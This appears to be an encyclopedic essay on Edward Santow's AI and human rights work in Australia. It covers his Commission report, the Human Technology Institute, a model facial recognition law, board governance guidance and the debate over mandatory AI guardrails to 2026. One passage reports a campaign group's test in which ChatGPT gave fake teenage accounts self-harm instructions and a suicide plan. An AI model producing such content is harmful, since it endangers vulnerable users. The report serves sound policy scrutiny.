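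Santow told the webinar that officials rarely want to violate anyone's rights. He thought the problem was that agencies bought systems from private companies without asking the right questions. A supplier might not realise, for example, that using someone's postcode could amount to using their race. His warning about buying software is sensible, but it does not explain Robodebt, where the government itself had chosen to average people's incomes.

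Some respondents to the consultation thought that consulting the public on each system would be too expensive and slow. Santow answered that careful design is slower at first, but repairing a harmful product later costs more and works less well. The Robodebt refunds are good evidence for this.

The Commission also wanted to stop the government from using AI to make decisions if it could not give the affected person reasons or a technical explanation. Santow said he had spent about two years asking leading experts whether complex neural networks could meet that standard. He concluded that most AI could give a meaningful explanation if it was designed well. This was optimistic, as researchers still disagree about whether explanations from large neural networks reflect how those systems reach their results.

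### An AI safety commissioner

The third proposal was an independent AI safety commissioner. The Commission used "safety" mainly to mean protecting people from unfair or unlawful decisions. The commissioner would train existing regulators, monitor how organisations used AI, advise Parliament and publish guidance. Sadler noted in *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* that the office could also audit the government's use of AI.

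The new commissioner would not regulate AI itself. The Commission argued that banks had always decided who could have a loan, and that the law on lending still applied when they used AI to do it. It said the regulators already responsible for banks needed technical help, and that a single regulator for every use of AI would be less effective. Some people wanted the new commissioner to promote innovation as well, but the Commission disagreed because plenty of companies were already doing that and far fewer bodies were looking after human rights.

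Santow made the same argument in the webinar, saying that AI mostly does things people have always done, but in new ways. That described the loan decisions and benefit checks he had in mind reasonably well, but it describes AI in 2026 poorly. This weakens the case for relying on existing regulators, because no bank or hospital regulator is responsible for a general-purpose system that people use for almost anything.

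The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the recommendations "reasonably moderate" compared with some overseas proposals for regulating digital platforms. The government, however, was more interested in getting businesses to use AI. On 18 June 2021, three weeks after the report came out, it announced a A$124 million AI Action Plan to speed up development and adoption, Mondaq reported. By March 2023 the government had not responded to the Commission's report, according to Biometric Update. The Commission repeated its call for an AI safety commissioner the next month in *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023), a submission to the United Nations.

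Some of the ideas made progress later. The report had recommended that people be able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, and Parliament created that right in 2024. Three law reform commissions had already proposed it, however, so Santow's project deserves only a small part of the credit. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute, but it is part of a government department, and the Commission had wanted an independent office. Santow returned to facial recognition at the Human Technology Institute, which proposed a model law.

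### Departure

In July 2021, shortly before Santow's term ended, UTS announced that he would lead a new programme there on the responsible use of AI, including training for senior people in business and government (Brookes, *Santow to lead UTS responsible tech unit*). He already knew the university well, as it had been a partner in the technology project, and Verity Firth, who ran the centre he was joining, had served on the project's reference group.

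In its farewell message, the Australian Human Rights Commission called the technology report one of Santow's landmark pieces of work and praised his work for refugees and people seeking asylum. The Commission's president, Rosalind Croucher, said he had "challenged and changed the course of human rights and technology in Australia". Croucher was a colleague rather than an independent assessor, and it was premature to say he had changed the course. Santow had made AI a human rights issue in Australia and produced a detailed plan for dealing with it, but when he left, the government had not adopted the pause, the impact assessments or the AI safety commissioner.

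## The Human Technology Institute and advice to government, since 2021

Santow started at UTS on 1 September 2021 as Industry Professor – Responsible Technology, in the university's Centre for Social Justice and Inclusion. His first task was the training programme the university had announced in July. UTS (2021) planned to teach senior people and to offer specialised courses for industries investing heavily in AI, such as finance, and general courses for everyone else. The university described both the risks and the potential economic benefits of AI, as Santow has done since. It warned that badly used AI could disadvantage women and people of colour applying for work or a mortgage, and quoted an estimate that automation could add $2.2 trillion to the Australian economy.

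A year later this work had grown into the Human Technology Institute (HTI), which Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched on 18 October 2022. Santow founded it with Nicholas Davis, a former commercial lawyer who had worked at the World Economic Forum on the social effects of new technology. In his launch speech, Santow listed his first colleagues' fields as technology policy, sociology, law, human rights, economics and communications. One of these colleagues was Sophie Farthing, his co-author on the Commission's technology report.

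Sally Cripps, a statistician, now leads the institute with the two founders. Profiles by the UN Global Compact Network Australia and FWD50, a digital government conference, describe three "laboratories" within it, for skills, tools and policy. In June 2026, ABC News (2026) still introduced Santow as a professor from the institute.

### Funding and partners

UTS paid for one of the institute's first projects, a proposed law on facial recognition. *Facial Recognition Technology* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) acknowledged that Microsoft had donated to a broader UTS programme on responsible technology. Microsoft had an interest in the result, having opposed the Commission's proposed pause on high-risk facial recognition the year before. The report rejected a general moratorium and called San Francisco's restrictions on its police "a limited and blunt instrument". But it also proposed a permanent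 ban on high-risk uses, with exceptions, which did little to favour a company that had opposed a temporary pause.

The institute's work with company boards has closer ties to business. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, funds it and has agreed to continue until 2027. The consulting firm KPMG, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian contribute advice. According to *Awareness to Action*, the institute's review of the programme, its staff published case studies of three organisations at the forefront of responsible AI: Telstra, KPMG and UTS. KPMG was a partner in the programme, and UTS is the institute's own university. Atlassian's co-founder, Scott Farquhar, chairs the Tech Council of Australia, which has told the government that existing regulation is enough.

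The institute discloses these ties. They make the case studies weak evidence of which practices work, though they don't show that anyone influenced the institute's advice.

### A model law for facial recognition

The proposed law would cover anyone who developed or used facial recognition in Australia, in government or business. Before using a system, they would have to assess its risk to human rights on five factors. Three of them work roughly like this:

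| Factor | Moderate | Significant | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Home, workplace, school | Stadium, pub, theatre | Street, library, supermarket |
| Function | Checking that someone is who they claim to be | Searching a database for a match | Inferring emotions, health or other traits |
| Consent | Everyone can accept or refuse | Some people can't | A large share of people can't |

The other two factors are how well the system performs, including any differences between groups of people, and whether it contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. On performance, an American government laboratory tested 293 algorithms for searching databases and found that the share of true matches they missed ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than half.

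The worst rating on any factor normally sets the overall level of risk. A bank that lets customers log in with their face instead of a password would probably be at the base level. A supermarket that scans everyone who comes in to find known shoplifters would be high-risk, because anybody can walk into a supermarket. The requirements increase with the risk:

- **Base-level:** register a public impact assessment, obey privacy law without the usual exemptions for small businesses and political parties, ask for consent, usually offer another way to get the service, and meet a technical standard
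- **Elevated:** also train staff, let a person review significant decisions, and accept a duty of care that people can enforce
- **High:** do not use the system, unless the regulator authorises it, it is for supervised academic research, or it falls under special rules for police and security agencies

Police could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, identify the dead and, in limited circumstances, find missing people. The 2021 pause had lacked such exceptions. A match could not be the only evidence of someone's identity, and a second officer, usually a more senior one, would check it before anyone acted on it. Police would need a "face warrant" from a judge or a similar independent authority to scan members of the public who were not suspects, either live or routinely.

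In a webinar Santow hosted while the project was under way, UTS's *Recording*, the American human rights lawyer Aaina Agarwal argued that warrants do not address the main danger. Even if police could use facial recognition only in cases of terrorism or child abduction, the cameras and databases would have to be in place beforehand, and she thought that was too great a risk in itself. Davis and colleagues partly addressed this by proposing to ban councils and private owners from connecting public cameras directly to live facial recognition. But police could still run recorded footage through the software afterwards, and a warrant would still allow live scanning, so most of what Agarwal feared would exist. Santow cannot easily dismiss her argument, because he repeated his own worry about overuse in the same webinar.

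The other weakness is that companies would rate their own systems. The institute thought it would cost too much for the regulator to check every assessment, so it relied on a public register, complaints and audits, which would require an active regulator. In 2021 the privacy commissioner found that the federal police and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, had both broken privacy law, but the Human Technology Institute (2022) noted that such enforcement was rare.

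The Human Rights Law Centre welcomed the proposal in *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* and urged the Attorney-General to act. The centre's spokesman, Kieran Pender, had been on the project's expert reference group, so his support was to be expected. The government has not taken up the idea. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) does not include a facial recognition law among the government's priorities for AI reform.

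### Advice for company boards

Santow contributed to the corporate governance programme but did not lead it. Lauren Solomon ran it until April 2024, and Llewellyn Spink runs it now, working with Davis. The programme began with a survey of 268 corporate leaders in late 2022 and early 2023. Most of them did not know where or how their organisations were using AI. About two-thirds of Australian organisations were already using AI or planning to, according to UTS's *Corporate leaders take note* (2023).

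The institute identified eight parts of good governance: clear responsibilities, governance structures, skilled people, strategy and policies, working practices, supporting infrastructure, consultation with the people affected, and monitoring. At a symposium in January 2024, participants reported that organisations had mostly worked on principles, policies and structures, and found consultation, skills and monitoring much harder. The institute's interviews with workers support this. A retail worker told the researchers that workers normally heard about a new system through rumours.

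Santow made similar points on the podcast that Mukherjee summarised. He said companies should not leave AI to a single "guru", and suggested a chief AI officer who works with every department. He also wanted managers to listen to staff such as nurses, who know which hospital alarms are false.

The programme also tried to show company leaders that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, workplace safety and directors' duties already applied to AI. Many of them thought AI was unregulated because Australia had no AI-specific law. Joseph Longo, then the chair of the corporate regulator, agreed in a speech at the symposium that AI was not "some kind of Wild West", though he titled the speech "We're Not There Yet: Current Regulation Around AI May Not Be Sufficient".

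In June 2024 the institute and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published a guide for directors, which the latter sent to 52,000 members. People downloaded it more than 8,000 times in the first week. The downloads suggest interest but don't show that companies changed what they did. In a separate survey that year, 78 per cent of organisations thought they were using AI responsibly, but only 29 per cent had adopted the practices that responsible use would involve. This gap is one of the better arguments against relying on voluntary guidance, which is mostly what the programme produces.

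### Machines in Our Image

In 2024 Santow published *Machines in Our Image: The Need for Human Rights in the Age of AI* with Daniel Nellor, a writer and playwright with a doctorate in philosophy. Their main argument is that AI "tethers us to the past" because it makes predictions from historical records. If a society has treated some people unfairly, its records will reflect this, and a system that learns from those records can repeat the unfairness in a new form.

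This is a good account of systems that score job applicants or borrowers. It doesn't fit Robodebt, which the authors called "rightly horrifying" when LexisNexis, their publisher, asked about dystopian uses of AI. Robodebt harmed people through bad arithmetic, not by learning from old prejudice. The argument is also less useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Almost a third of the organisations in an HTI survey were using them in late 2025, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *A Director’s Guide to AI Governance* (second edition, 2026).

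Santow and Nellor told LexisNexis that they were "cautiously optimistic" about regulation. They thought most existing laws applied to AI, but that nobody had enforced them rigorously or consistently. They also thought some new law was needed, and that it too would be useless without enforcement.

### The mandatory guardrails

In 2024, Husic appointed Santow to the government's AI Expert Group, which advised on reforms to make AI safe and reliable, including "guardrails", or duties for the people who develop and use it. In UTS's *Ed Santow appointed to AI Expert Group*, he said that the government should also listen to the public, business and community groups, because good reform was "never just the domain of technical experts". FWD50 lists other advisory posts, including on federal bodies for government services and quantum technology. He has also served on the AI review committee of the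 New South Wales government, whose police ran the scheme that first drew him to the subject.

In 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which set out ten guardrails. Santow, who helped develop it, told the podcast that companies had asked for practical guidance and "no more fluffy principles". They could use the standard to sort their AI systems by risk and decide what to do about each one. In October 2025 the government replaced it with guidance that reduced the ten guardrails to six practices.

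Husic also wanted a separate Act to impose mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. He lost his ministry after the May 2025 election, and that December the government released a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that the plan "essentially shelves" the guardrails. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government also dropped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

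Husic told ABC News that the government had "blinked" because it was afraid of provoking Donald Trump. His successor, Tim Ayres, denied that the decision had anything to do with the Trump administration. *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, pointed to a meeting between Ayres and Farquhar in May 2025, but accepted that this did not prove anything was decided there. These accounts do not establish why the government changed its mind.

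In the ABC's story, Santow commented on privacy and not on the decision to drop the guardrails. In its plan, the government had praised Australia's "robust privacy protections". Santow called privacy law "dangerously out of date", because most of it was written before the internet, and thought updating it was probably the most useful thing the government could do to stop people's personal information being used against them.

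Santow's criticism was narrower than Husic's, and he may have been less able to object. Ayres told the ABC that existing laws gave enough protection if they were properly enforced. Santow had been saying for years that most existing laws applied to AI and needed better enforcement. He also thought those laws were insufficient, but the government could ignore that point and accept the rest of his argument.

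### Lighter or stricter rules

Ministers have a reasonable case for not passing a general AI law. Ayres doubted that an Act drafted in 2026 would suit the technology of 2027, "let alone 2030". MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) reported that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, argued that a single AI regulator made little sense when AI would be in every part of the economy. He wanted the new AI Safety Institute to identify risks and refer them to the agencies already responsible. In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, King (2026), writing for the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, argued that data centres, the training of models and the use of AI raise different problems. Santow agrees with much of this, and in 2021 he too preferred existing regulators to a single new one.

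He disagrees that safety rules hold back innovation. "We don't need to make that trade-off," he told the podcast, because Australia needs to be "more competent" at developing and adopting AI. He also argues that safeguards help adoption, since people have to trust a technology before they will welcome it. In another podcast, Technology & Security's *Australia's AI future*, he discussed why Australians had been quick to use AI but remained sceptical of it.

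This has some support. Charlton was responding to a report in which the Tech Policy Design Institute found that regulation could increase adoption. But HTI's own surveys suggest that distrust has not slowed companies down much. The share of organisations that were using AI or planned to use it rose from 64 per cent in 2022 to 90 per cent in late 2025, and Australia had no general AI law in that time.

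Some rules also involve real trade-offs. Farquhar complained that, to train a model in Australia, he would need a deal with "every single recording artist in the entire world". The government has refused to create a copyright exemption for training models. It may be right to protect artists, but no amount of competence will give both sides what they want. Santow's facial recognition law would probably require the supermarket to stop using the technology to look for shoplifters, which may also be a good trade-off.

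People who want stricter rules worry that enforcement, such as a lawsuit, usually begins after someone has been hurt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up fake teenage accounts and asked ChatGPT about suicide. Its chief executive told the ABC that the chatbot explained how to self-harm "safely" within two minutes and had produced a full suicide plan within 65. OpenAI replied that it had safeguards and was strengthening them. Mandatory testing before release might have caught the problem before a child could follow the advice.

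This is why Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) described testing, risk plans and transparency as "basic demands of any technology company". The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had advised Santow's project at the Commission, also called for regulation in UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026). Better enforcement, which Santow emphasises most, would not fully address their concern. His facial recognition proposal comes much closer, because it would require an assessment before anyone used the technology.

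The government has since partly reversed its position. In a speech on 15 July 2026, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media" and announced national AI standards and an Office of AI in his own department (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). Baker McKenzie expected a bill in early 2027, with strict requirements for data centres and more protection for artists. Five days after the speech, the government published a list of consumer safety priorities that included a duty on AI companies to prevent harm, a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, and the privacy reform that Santow had asked for.

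A parliamentary committee finished its own inquiry in November and made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* mentions a new safety regulator among the committee's ideas. A regulator with its own powers would go further than the AI safety commissioner Santow proposed in 2021, which would mainly have helped existing regulators.
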